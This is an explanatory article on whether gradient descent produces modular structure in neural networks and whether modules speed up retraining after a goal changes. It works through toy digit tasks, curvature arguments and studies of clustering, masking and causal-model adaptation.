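# Does gradient descent find modular structure that lets a neural network switch tasks quickly?

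## What do modular structure and fast switching mean in a neural network?

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. A unit adds up its scaled inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes on the result. Units are usually arranged in layers, with the input (such as the pixels of a picture) at one end and the output at the other. Because the functions are fixed, the weights determine what the network computes.

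Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. The function that training asks the network to compute, as the loss expresses it, is the network's goal, or objective. Gradient descent calculates for each weight w how the loss L would change if w rose a little, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

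w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times. The slope is usually estimated from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights.

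The loss depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. Still, people who examine trained networks sometimes find sub-circuits, which are sets of weights or units that together compute one identifiable function. A module is a part of the network whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the network.

Researchers are interested in modules partly because a network trained on one goal sometimes performs well on another after very little further training. If the network consists of modules, or contains a sub-circuit required for both goals, then only a small part has to change, which would explain the speed. But the two goals might also just be similar, in which case the network would adapt quickly whatever its internal structure.

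### Two solutions to one task

For example, a network might receive a picture of two handwritten digits side by side and have to output a times the first digit plus b times the second. The values of a and b change from time to time. The network doesn't receive them as input, so they affect it only through the loss. When a = b = 1, the correct output for a picture of 7 and 2 is 9. After a change to a = 3 and b = −2, the correct output for the same picture is 17.

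In the modular solution, one group of units takes the left half of the picture as input and outputs the value of the left digit through a single unit. Another group does the same for the right half. A last unit adds the two values with weights a and b. When the goal changes, both digit recognisers remain correct and only a and b need new values.

Now suppose that the last layer before the output has a hundred units, one for each possible pair of digits. The unit for "7 and 2" switches on only when the picture shows that pair, and the weight on its outgoing connection is the answer, 9. This network is a lookup table in which every unit depends on both digits. On the goal a = b = 1, it scores the same as the modular network. After the change to 3 and −2, 96 of its 100 outgoing weights are wrong (four pairs, such as 3 and 2, happen to keep their answers), and correcting the entry for 7 and 2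 doesn't correct the entry for 7 and 3. Most entangled networks would be messier, with units that respond to overlapping sets of pairs.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull but are very different inside. One came from Picbreeder, where people bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked, and a small network drew each picture by turning pixel coordinates into colours. The other learned to draw the skull by ordinary SGD. Changing one particular weight in the bred network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, whereas weight changes in the SGD network mostly produce incoherent distortions.

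Kumar and colleagues call the second network fractured, because it handles what should be one function with several redundant mechanisms, and entangled, because functions that should be independent disturb one another. The lookup table is also fractured, since the value of a 7 is spread across 19 of its entries. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that conventional SGD tends to produce such networks in general, including large models. The skull example isn't enough to support that, because it is a toy task and the tidy network came from people selecting by eye, not from any form of gradient descent. It does show that networks with the same outputs can have different internal structures.

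*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives an even smaller example, the V-shaped function y = |x|. A person can build a network for it by hand in which one weight sets the slope of both arms, so that changing this weight gives y = k|x| for every x. Lehman and Stanley write that most networks that learn the curve from scratch have no such weight. These networks fit the curve on the interval that the training examples cover, but a small change to a weight does not alter the curve in any orderly way.

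### Structure, function and reuse

A neural network can be modular in structure or in function. Structural modularity depends on the pattern and strength of the connections, which are dense within each group of units and sparse between groups. Functional modularity depends on what the parts do, and the natural test is to remove one. For example, in a network that recognises a pair of digits, the part that recognises the left digit is a functional module if deleting it ruins recognition of the left digit but not the right.

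Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used small networks to test whether you can tell what each module does from the wiring. Each network had two modules of 25 units, and each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even, so a module could do its part by recognising its own digit and sending the other module one bit (odd or even). Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the modules and measured specialisation in three ways, one of which was to silence a module and see which digit the network could no longer report.

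The modules specialised only weakly even when fewer than one in nine of the possible connections between them were in place, a level that the usual graph measure rates as very modular. Specialisation rose sharply when the modules were almost cut off from each other. At one in nine, there are still about 70 connections in each direction, which can presumably carry much more than one bit.

A network's units can also separate by function when its connections are barely modular. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to split a mixture of two chaotic signals into its components. They divided the units into two halves and added a penalty to the loss on how much the activity of one half reveals about the other. When they left out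 the usual penalty on squared weights, the activity still fell into two clear groups, scoring 0.38 on a scale where zero means no more grouping than chance, while the connections scored 0.013. The study inferred function from correlations between units, which is a weaker test than removing parts of the network.

The division of labour did not improve performance either. Tomoda and colleagues ran 20 networks with the penalty on shared information and 20 without it on a task of remembering two independent bits, and all 40 succeeded. The networks without the penalty mixed both bits across both halves. Their average error was 0.166, compared with 0.146 for the divided networks, but the difference was not significant, so the scores could not be used to tell the two kinds of network apart.

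Functional modularity can involve specialisation, where a part serves one task, and reuse, where a part serves several. The left-hand digit recogniser specialises in the left half of the picture, and the network reuses it for every goal, whatever a and b are. A network could also use a single recogniser for both halves, since a 7 looks the same on either side, but the loss does not require this.

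Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested nearly this situation. They trained networks to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d (both modulo 100), with different input and output units for each. They then froze each network's weights and trained a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps the weights one sum needs and deletes the others. The two sums relied on largely separate weights, although the operation is the same. In a feedforward network, where signals run once from input to output, deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 94 per cent. The network had specialised its weights for each sum instead of reusing them for both. These networks were small, and the separate inputs and outputs made sharing harder, but Kumar and colleagues described much the same redundancy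 five years later.

Reuse can also occur without specialisation, usually because designers build it in. For example, a convolutional network applies the same set of weights at every position in an image, so the same detector works across the whole image.

### What counts as a switch

People describe at least three different events as a network switching tasks, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to another.

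The simplest way to switch tasks is to change a task cue while the weights stay fixed. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks either to add or to multiply two numbers, with an extra input that specified the operation. The same weights handled both operations, and changing that input switched between them. The digit network would switch this way if its input included a and b. A language model also does this when it follows the instruction in its prompt.

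Gates are a second way to switch tasks quickly. A gate is a variable that scales the output of one part of the network. If the gates change quickly and the weights beneath them change slowly, the network can keep its parts and change how much each one contributes. In the modular digit network, the two final weights already work like gates, because a scales the left recogniser's output and b scales the right's.

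The masks from the adding and multiplying experiment act as crude gates that turn single weights fully on or off. With the addition mask applied, the feedforward network tended to add even when the cue was for multiplication. A recurrent network masked in the same way tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. Gates that could switch the feedforward network therefore existed, but the experimenters found them after training, and the network had no mechanism of its own for setting them.

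The last possibility is a short phase of retraining, in which the goal changes and gradient descent continues from the old weights. This is the only option for the digit task above, because a and b are hidden and something has to change in response to the loss. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained their networks this way, first towards a related target (for |x|, a different slope) and then back again, using examples from only half of the input range. Networks with the orderly structure forgot far less on the other half. This result measures damage to old knowledge, not the speed of learning the new goal, so it bears on fast switching only indirectly. They also found that if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke up the orderly structure, even though changing one weight would have been enough.

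A network switches faster if it needs fewer training steps or examples to reach a set performance after the goal changes. If the goal changes at step 0 and the threshold for the new loss is ε, the number of steps needed is the smallest t for which the loss on the new goal is at most ε. The choice of threshold can change which network is faster, because one may reach a rough solution sooner and another an exact one sooner. A network with a task cue needs zero steps by this definition, because it has already been trained on both tasks.

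In the digit task, two examples are enough in principle for the modular network, since a picture of 1 and 0 reveals a, and a picture of 0 and 1 reveals b. The lookup table needs at least 96, one for every entry that has become wrong. Gradient descent will need more than the minimum in both cases, because it moves in small steps and can disturb recogniser weights that were already correct.

### Three claims that can come apart

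The idea that modules explain fast retraining bundles together three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

The discovery claim is that gradient descent finds modules or shared sub-circuits without anyone building them in, perhaps helped by a suitable schedule of goals. The way to test it is to look inside trained networks. The 2020 networks trained to add give it mixed support, since they developed specialised parts but did not reuse them. The skull example is evidence against it in one small case.

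The speed claim is that modular structure lets a network switch goals faster. Testing it requires networks that do equally well on the old goal but differ in structure, so that we can compare how quickly they learn the new one. The claim could be true even if gradient descent never found modules, because an engineer could build them in by hand. It could also fail in a modular network if the modules discard information that the new goal requires. For example, two digit recognisers that keep only the value of each digit would not help a network identify which digit was drawn with the thicker pen.

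A network can also switch tasks quickly without being modular. For example, the last two units of a digit network might hold the sum of the two digits and their difference (left minus right). Removing either unit would lose information about both digits, so this layer has no separate module for each digit. If a new goal is to output a times the left digit plus b times the right digit, the network can meet it by setting the weight on the sum to (a + b)/2 and the weight on the difference to (a − b)/2. The modular network would also need to change two weights.

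Whether weight decay promotes modular structure may depend on which kind of modularity one means. In the signal-splitting networks of Tomoda and colleagues, which also had the penalty on shared information, restoring weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) raised the structural score from 0.013 to 0.088 but left the functional score about the same. Weight decay might therefore make the connections more modular without changing what the parts do, and it is far from clear that this alone would make task switching faster.

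## Why would modules make switching faster?

The argument that modules speed up switching is that fewer parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) have to change when the goal does. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, mentored by the researcher John Wentworth, made this argument in *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts about where modularity comes from. In a network with no particular structure, it is hard to alter one thing without disturbing the rest, so a new goal may require changing nearly all the parameters. If a modular network confines the change to a module with a tenth of the parameters, the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts them, has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

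### Modular changes of goal

The argument applies only if the change of goal is itself modular. Earlier work on alternating goals had relied on intuition to judge this, so the team wrote a definition. A change from loss L₁ to loss L₂ is modular if some network N₁ reaches the lowest possible value of L₁, some network N₂ does the same for L₂, and the two networks have identical parameters except within a single submodule. The team assumed networks with far more parameters than the task requires. The digit task meets the definition because the modular networks for a = b = 1 and for a = 3, b = −2 differ in only two weights.

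This definition applies to pairs of goals. It requires that suitable networks exist among all possible parameter settings, but the team acknowledged that training might never find them.

A commenter pointed out that the definition is also too easy to satisfy. Often a tenth of a network's parameters would be enough to compute the desired function. Two networks with unrelated goals, such as adding digits and telling cats from dogs, could therefore both use the same tenth of their parameters and leave the rest unused. The networks would differ only in that tenth, so the change from one to the other would count as modular even though the goals have nothing in common.

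The commenter thought that grading changes by how few parameters differ would not help much, because the grade would mostly reflect how hard the goals are. The commenter thought it would be better to discard the parameters that do nothing and apply the definition to the rest, although people could then exploit the test used to identify those parameters. A member of the team accepted the objection and preferred this repair. He hoped to identify the parameters that matter by measuring the information shared between a module and the output, but the team did not yet have such a measure. The digit task still qualifies under the repaired definition, because the network uses both recognisers and they stay the same.

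### Curvature and the number of weights

Counting dimensions makes most sense for blind search, such as simulated evolution, which changes weights at random and keeps the improvements. Each extra weight gives a random change another way to make the network worse. Gradient descent calculates the slope for all the weights at once, so a network with a thousand times as many wrong weights does not necessarily need a thousand times as many steps.

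Near a minimum, its speed depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. *Why Momentum Really Works*, a tutorial on optimisation, works this out for a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl. The bowl has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ, and the error along each direction shrinks independently of the others. With step size η,

error after k steps = (1 − ηλ)ᵏ × starting error

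The error grows in any direction where ηλ exceeds 2, so the steepest direction limits the step size, and progress is slow in the shallow directions. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. At the best fixed step size, the slowest error is multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. For a given κ, the number of weights doesn't affect this rate. A bowl with ten thousand weights and equal curvature in every direction takes one step, while a bowl with two weights and κ = 100 can take 231 steps to bring the error down to 1 per cent of its starting value.

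The team knew this complicated its argument. It guessed that the condition number of a typical network with D parameters grows at a rate between √D and D, and asked readers for advice. If that is right, a module with a tenth of the parameters would cut the number of steps by a factor of three to ten. Linear algebra does show that when the loss is a quadratic bowl and some weights are already correct, holding those weights fixed never raises the condition number for the rest.

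In the digit task, suppose that the two recognisers are correct and stay fixed, and that they report digits on a scale where the average is zero and the variance is one. Suppose also that the left and right digits are uncorrelated. If the network's current final weights are â and b̂, half the mean squared error is

L = ½[(â − a)² + (b̂ − b)²]

The curvature is 1 in both directions. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies both errors by 0.9, so they fall below 1 per cent of their starting size after 44 steps (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). With a step size of 1, both errors would be zero after one step.

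If the recognisers output the raw digits from 0 to 9 instead, the averages are no longer zero, and the gradient for each weight also depends on the other weight. The curvatures become 8.25 and 48.75. A step size of 0.1 now makes the error grow, and training can take 14 steps even with the best step size. The modules and the number of wrong weights are the same as before.

If all hundred pairs of digits are equally common, each entry in the lookup table affects the loss on 1 per cent of examples, so the curvature is 0.01 in every direction. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes 4,603 steps to reach 1 per cent error. But the condition number is 1, so a step size of 100 would correct all 96 wrong entries in one step.

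That single step requires the exact slope, averaged over every pair. With random batches, seeing each of the 96 wrong pairs at least once takes about 515 examples on average. The modular network's advantage over the table is therefore clearer when measured in examples than in steps.

### Gradient descent also moves the correct modules

The figure of 44 steps assumes that the recognisers stay fixed, which ordinary gradient descent does not ensure. If r is the output of the left recogniser and φ is one of its weights, the slope for φ is the average of

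(output − target) × â × ∂r/∂φ

Just after the switch, the output is far from the new target, so this slope is generally nonzero even though the recogniser is correct. The loss doesn't indicate which part of the network is wrong.

Suppose that each recogniser has one adjustable weight, a gain that multiplies its output, and that all gains and final weights start at 1. On the left, the product of the gain and the final weight has to rise from 1 to 3. Gradient descent raises both together, and with a step size of 0.1 the error falls below 1 per cent of its starting value in 8 steps, compared with 44 when only the final weight changes.

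On the right, the product has to go from 1 to −2. The gain and the final weight shrink towards zero together, and because they always remain equal, their product can't become negative and gets stuck at zero. In practice, noise from random batches would make the two unequal and let the product become negative, but only after some delay. With a fixed recogniser, the final weight would cross zero without slowing down.

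Real recognisers have many weights, and changing them unevenly could also distort the values of some digits. This may be what happened when Lehman and Stanley moved the slope of |x| too far and gradient descent broke up the orderly structure. An obvious remedy is to give the final weights a larger step size than the recognisers.

### The same argument in causal learning

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about models of cause and effect. Rain, for example, causes people to open umbrellas. A causal model stores how often it rains, and how often umbrellas are open when it is raining and when it isn't. An anticausal model stores how often umbrellas are open, and how often it is raining when they are open and when they aren't. Both can describe the same data equally well.

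If the climate becomes wetter, the causal model only has to update how often it rains, but both parts of the anticausal model become wrong. When each variable can take N values, the causal model must re-estimate N − 1 numbers (9 when N = 10), and the anticausal model must re-estimate N² − 1 (99 when N = 10). Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of this case. The causal model typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples.

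They then used the speed of adaptation as a training signal, which they called a meta-transfer objective. The learner began undecided about which variable was the cause and identified the right one within 500 rounds of change and adaptation. If this works in general, fast adaptation shows that a model has divided its knowledge correctly.

In this setting, gradient descent leaves correct modules unchanged on average. Bengio and colleagues proved that the expected slope is zero for a correctly trained module if its inputs are the true causes and the mechanism it describes has not changed. The proof works because the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each module. The digit network instead has a single error, for the final sum, which gradient descent passes back through both recognisers.

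Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, argued that counting parameters does not properly explain the result, because the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters must change. They depend on δ, the squared distance between the starting parameters and the nearest optimum for the new data. After T steps, the expected excess loss is at most

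(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T)

where c sets the step size and B limits the size of the slope. B is the same for both models, so the one that starts closer should adapt faster. When the cause changes, δ is at least N times as large for the anticausal model, which agrees with the earlier result.

Suppose instead that someone hands out open umbrellas at random, whatever the weather. The causal model now has one part to rewrite and the anticausal model has two, so by this count the causal model should still adapt faster. Yet Le Priol and colleagues proved that the anticausal model can start closer to its new optimum. In their simulations with N = 20, the anticausal model adapted faster when they generated the data as in the 2019 study, and neither model was consistently faster when they generated it differently. The causal model still adapted faster on a balanced mixture of the two kinds of change. *Adaptation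 Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) applies the same distance measure to models with a sensitive attribute and finds that the causal model starts no farther from its new optimum than the anticausal model in the scenarios it covers, though some of these results need extra conditions.

With more variables, getting the direction of causation right seems to matter less. In *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) modeled systems of 10 or 20 variables, with a small separate network predicting each variable. In the "monolithic" models, every network took all the other variables as input, while in the structured models each took only its variable's causes, only its effects, or both. When the system changed, the structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, but the models that used only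 causes were just slightly faster than the other structured models. In the monolithic models, gradient descent also heavily updated most of the networks that the change had not affected. This suggests that restricting each network's inputs accounts for most of the speedup. The researchers set most of these restrictions by hand, so the experiment is better evidence that modular structure speeds up switching than that training finds such structure unaided.

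### Networks tuned to one particular switch

If distance matters more than the number of parameters, an entangled network might switch faster than a modular one. The AI Safety Camp team raised this possibility after failing to replicate a 2005 experiment by Kashtan and Alon, in which simulated evolution produced modular networks under alternating goals. The team suspected that repeating the same switch favours networks tuned to that switch, whether or not they are modular.

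The digit task allows such a network. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two digits, and suppose that one unit carries their sum and another carries 2x₁ − 3x₂, with a weight s on the second:

output = (x₁ + x₂) + s(2x₁ − 3x₂)

Setting s = 0 gives the goal a = b = 1, and setting s = 1 gives a = 3, b = −2. Both units depend on both digits, yet one weight controls the whole switch. The squared distance between these settings is 1, compared with 13 for the modular network and 12,750 for the lookup table with raw digits. Distance is only a rough guide, because the three networks also differ in the size of their slopes. With the scaled digits and a step size of 0.1, the tuned network reaches 1 per cent error in 4 steps instead of 44.

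Suppose the next goal is a = 2, b = 5. Starting from a = b = 1, changing s alone leaves 55 per cent of the loss, so the non-modular network also has to adjust the weight on the sum. Its two units carry overlapping information, which makes the condition number 6.9. Even at the best step size it can need 16 steps, while the modular network still needs only one at its own best step size, for any a and b.

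So modules should help with related goals that the network has not trained on, but not necessarily with a switch it has practised many times. The team proposed drawing goals at random from a large set sharing the same subtasks, so that no particular switch recurs. It had not tested this explanation, and noted that its evolutionary search might simply have failed to find modular solutions.

### Modules and broad minima

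The team also conjectured that modular solutions lie in broader minima, where the weights can move further before the loss rises much. One argument for this is that a module passes little information to the rest of the network, so its internal weights can vary in many ways without affecting anything outside it. But the same is true of an entire network if you treat it as one module, and splitting it in two adds a constraint, because the signal between the halves must also be right. A member of the team agreed that the argument was unconvincing. He thought it more likely that modular solutions are more general and that general solutions are broader. The team said its experiments on small networks seemed to support the conjecture, but gave no figures.

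CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, tried to formalize this. In their simplest case, a network's output is a weighted sum of features, quantities calculated from the input. When such a network fits its training data perfectly, the curvature of its loss depends on the average products of pairs of features. Large, independent features make the minimum steep, and features that duplicate one another create flat directions. A commenter objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number and that the example is contrived, because its output is linear in the weights.

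Even if the result holds more widely, a minimum can be broad for reasons unrelated to modularity. If the digit network contains two identical copies of the left recogniser, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. This redundancy makes the minimum broader, but Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as a sign of fracture. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a later post, describes broadness as a once popular way to judge how well a network generalises that has mostly gone out of fashion.

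A broad minimum is easier to find, so the conjecture might help explain how gradient descent finds modules. It gives less reason to expect fast switching. In the digit task, the curvature along the final weights is the same for every goal, and where that curvature is low, gradient descent takes longer to reach the values a new goal requires.

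## Do networks trained in the ordinary way contain modules?

The answer depends on how researchers measure modularity. They can examine the connections alone, or remove part of a network and record which functions get worse.

### Measures based on connections

Structural measures usually treat a network as a graph, in which the units are points and the lines between them are connections. The strength of each line is the absolute value of the weight. The most common score, Q, compares the connections inside each group of units with the number expected by chance:

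Q = Σ [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the groups, and m is the number of connections in the whole network. For each group, e is the number of connections inside it and d is the number of connection ends attached to its units. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if every connection were cut and the ends rejoined at random. For a weighted graph, m, e and d are sums of connection strengths instead of counts.

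Take a network with four lower units and four upper units. On the left, two lower units each connect to two upper units, which makes four connections. The right side has the same pattern, and one extra connection crosses from left to right. There are nine connections in total, and each side has four internal connections and nine of the 18 ends, so

Q = 2 × [ 4/9 − (9/18)² ] = 0.39

Without the crossing connection, Q would be 0.5, the highest possible score for two groups. If every lower unit connected to every upper unit, Q for the same two groups would be 0.

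Researchers score a whole network by searching for the grouping with the highest Q. Even a random network nearly always has some grouping that scores above zero, so they need to compare the network's score with those of similar random networks.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses a different score, the normalised cut or n-cut, which is lower for more modular networks. For each group, it divides the total strength of the connections that leave the group by the total strength of all the connection ends in it, then adds up the results. The example network scores 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.22, and the fully connected version scores 1. If you pick a group at random, then pick one of its connection ends in proportion to strength, the chance that the connection leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, which is 0.11 in the example.

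Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut takes too long for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It computes eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A holds the connection strengths and D holds the total strength at each unit. The eigenvectors give each unit coordinates, and strongly connected units tend to be close together. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby units.

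Graph measures can be misleading because they ignore the combined effect of connections. Suppose the left digit recogniser sends its output to two identical units in the right recogniser, with a weight of 5 on each connection, and the next unit subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The two signals cancel, so the left digit has no effect on the right recogniser, but the graph shows two strong connections between the recognisers. Connection strengths can also be arbitrary. Many networks use units that output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the connection strengths in the graph but not the function the network computes.

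### Measures based on removal

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network and measuring what the network can no longer do. The strongest evidence of modules is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms function A and spares B, while removing another part harms B and spares A. Ablation can miss a part that has a backup copy, because the copy keeps working. It can also exaggerate a part's importance, since silencing units may push the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training.

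The learned masks of Csordás and colleagues help to choose what to remove. Each weight i gets a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the procedure draws a pattern of ones and zeros from these probabilities, multiplies the frozen weights by it and runs the network on one subtask. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce

subtask loss + α Σ lᵢ

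The second term lowers the probability of keeping any weight that the subtask doesn't need, and α sets how strongly. At the end, the mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The masks have to be binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so create a new function.

Choosing which weights to keep is still a kind of training, so a mask might create a subnetwork that the full network does not rely on. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the masks, deleting the weights that a subtask seemed to need and keeping the others. If the network can still do the subtask, the deleted weights were not the ones responsible for it. The result of this test is clear only when two subtasks use entirely separate weights.

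### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes. They divided each network into 12 clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights, so any difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged them.

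They also tested several changes to training. Pruning gradually set 90 per cent of the weights to zero. Dropout silenced a random half of the units at each step. An L1 penalty added the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty added the sum of their squares. The results for handwritten digits, averaged over five runs, were:

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
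|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Ordinary training produced more clustering than expected by chance, but the clusters were weak. On average across the 12 clusters, about 84 per cent of a cluster's connection strength led out of it, compared with 85 per cent in the shuffled copies. Pruning and dropout together lowered this to 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. These clusters hardly fit the definition of a module as a part that interacts weakly with the rest.

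The L1 and L2 penalties had erratic effects. An L1 penalty concentrates strength in a few connections. Shuffling presumably scatters these into small, nearly isolated groups, which would explain why the shuffled copies had very low n-cuts. The L2 penalty also sometimes cut small groups off from the rest of the network. When this brought the n-cut close to zero, Filan and colleagues discarded the run and trained again, so the L2 figures leave out the most extreme cases.

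In small convolutional networks, an L2 penalty produced clear clusters before pruning (8.05, compared with 10.25 for the shuffles) but not afterwards (10.75, compared with 9.76). In VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, an L2 penalty alone left the networks far less clustered than their shuffles. The clear clustering in VGG-16 came from combining pruning with dropout. These experiments used the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the L2 penalty was not equivalent to weight decay, as it would be in plain gradient descent.

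Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other people had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. The differences were often small, such as 4.13 compared with 4.19 for ResNet-50.

To test whether dividing a task into parts produces clusters, they put two digits side by side and trained networks to report the last digit of their sum. This is close to the digit task with a = b = 1. For comparison, they trained other networks to name the digit shown in two pictures of the same digit. After pruning, the summing networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and the naming networks had 8.92, against 9.04. With clothes instead of digits, the summing networks again stood out more from their shuffles, although their n-cuts were slightly higher than those of the naming networks. These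 results fit the idea that independent subtasks encourage clusters, but the n-cut does not measure whether the clusters match the left and right halves.

Another experiment weakens that interpretation. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 pictures of random noise with random labels, which contain no subtasks to split up. The networks without dropout all memorised the labels. After pruning, they scored 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, which made them about as clustered as the networks trained on real digits. On 60,000 noise pictures, too many to memorise, the trained networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to form with any sort of learning, even when the task has no meaningful parts.

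The results also depend on how many clusters Filan and colleagues looked for. Pruned networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters, but with two, none of the 40 networks was significantly more clustered than shuffled versions of itself.

Filan and colleagues easily made the fully connected networks more clustered. They assigned the units to ten random groups and weakened the connections between groups before training. After training and pruning, the n-cut on handwritten digits was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and test accuracy did not fall. A penalty on eigenvalues of the connection matrix also lowered the n-cut in smaller networks, though with pruning it reduced test accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent. The first result suggests that gradient descent largely keeps clusters present at the start and can train an accurate network despite them, but it doesn't show that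 the clusters are useful.

### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues argued that clustering units cannot show whether a network is functionally modular, because one unit can carry signals for two functions that each have their own weights. When functions share units in this way, grouping the units will not separate the functions, but masking individual weights can.

They tested specialisation and reuse with different tasks. For specialisation, they used the networks that either add or multiply, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests that the network partly separated the operations in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so some lack of overlap was to be expected.

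To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues used the networks that compute a + b and c + d. As described earlier, the feedforward version learned two separate adders, even though it received only one pair of numbers per pass and could have used a single adder for both sums. The recurrent version received both pairs together, but it had several time steps and could have reused one adder by doing the sums in turn. Deleting its weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2 per cent and left accuracy on the second at 100 per cent. When they gave the recurrent network one pair at a time, it still learned two adders, and the same test gave accuracies of 4 and 96 per cent.

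Together, the two tasks suggest that networks share weights mainly between functions that have the same inputs and outputs, whether or not the functions are similar.

A third experiment, by Csordás and colleagues, comes closer to a change of goal. They trained a network on a series of tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way. A new first layer could unscramble the pixels, so the later layers could stay the same. The experimenters reset the first layer for each task and froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used, but left them available for reuse. Training mostly used fresh weights until none were left. When the experimenters biased the masks towards old weights, the later layers shared many weights across tasks, so gradient descent had missed a solution that it could have reached.

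They suggest this happens because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, a network must bring it numbers from different places in the same format, then send the answers to different places. An ordinary layer has no separate mechanism for moving a signal without changing it, so the same weights must learn both to move signals and to transform them.

Similar duplication appeared in SCAN, a language task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. After the networks had learned the full task, the experimenters trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in all sorts of combinations. A network with one general rule for "twice" should keep that rule and still handle "jump twice". But accuracy on combinations containing "jump" dropped sharply, both in a recurrent network and in a transformer, the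 type of network behind current language models. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half the output weights for the jump action. The networks had apparently learned some combinations separately, even though all the combinations follow the same rules.

Csordás and colleagues found weights in image classifiers that mattered for a single class. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have a blue background. Performance on the other classes fell only slightly.

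### Modules that no single unit belongs to

Removing units or weights one set at a time can miss a module that is spread across many units. For example, the last two units of the digit network hold the sum and the difference of the digits. Adding the two outputs and halving gives the left digit, and subtracting them and halving gives the right digit. The two digits occupy separate directions in the network's activity, even though no unit represents only one of them.

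Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such directions. If h is the list of activities in a layer, they learn a matrix M and split the transformed list Mh into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They compare three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds only if different units serve different functions.
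- An orthogonal matrix rotates the axes. Apart from a change of scale, this is enough for the network with the sum and the difference.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch the space and change the angles between axes. The network tuned to one switch, whose units hold x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − 3x₂, needs this.

To test the result by ablation, they transform the activity at every time step, set one block to zero and transform the activity back. They then measure the drop in accuracy on each task. The double dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two side effects, or zero if this is negative. For example, if the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the side effects are 10 and 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

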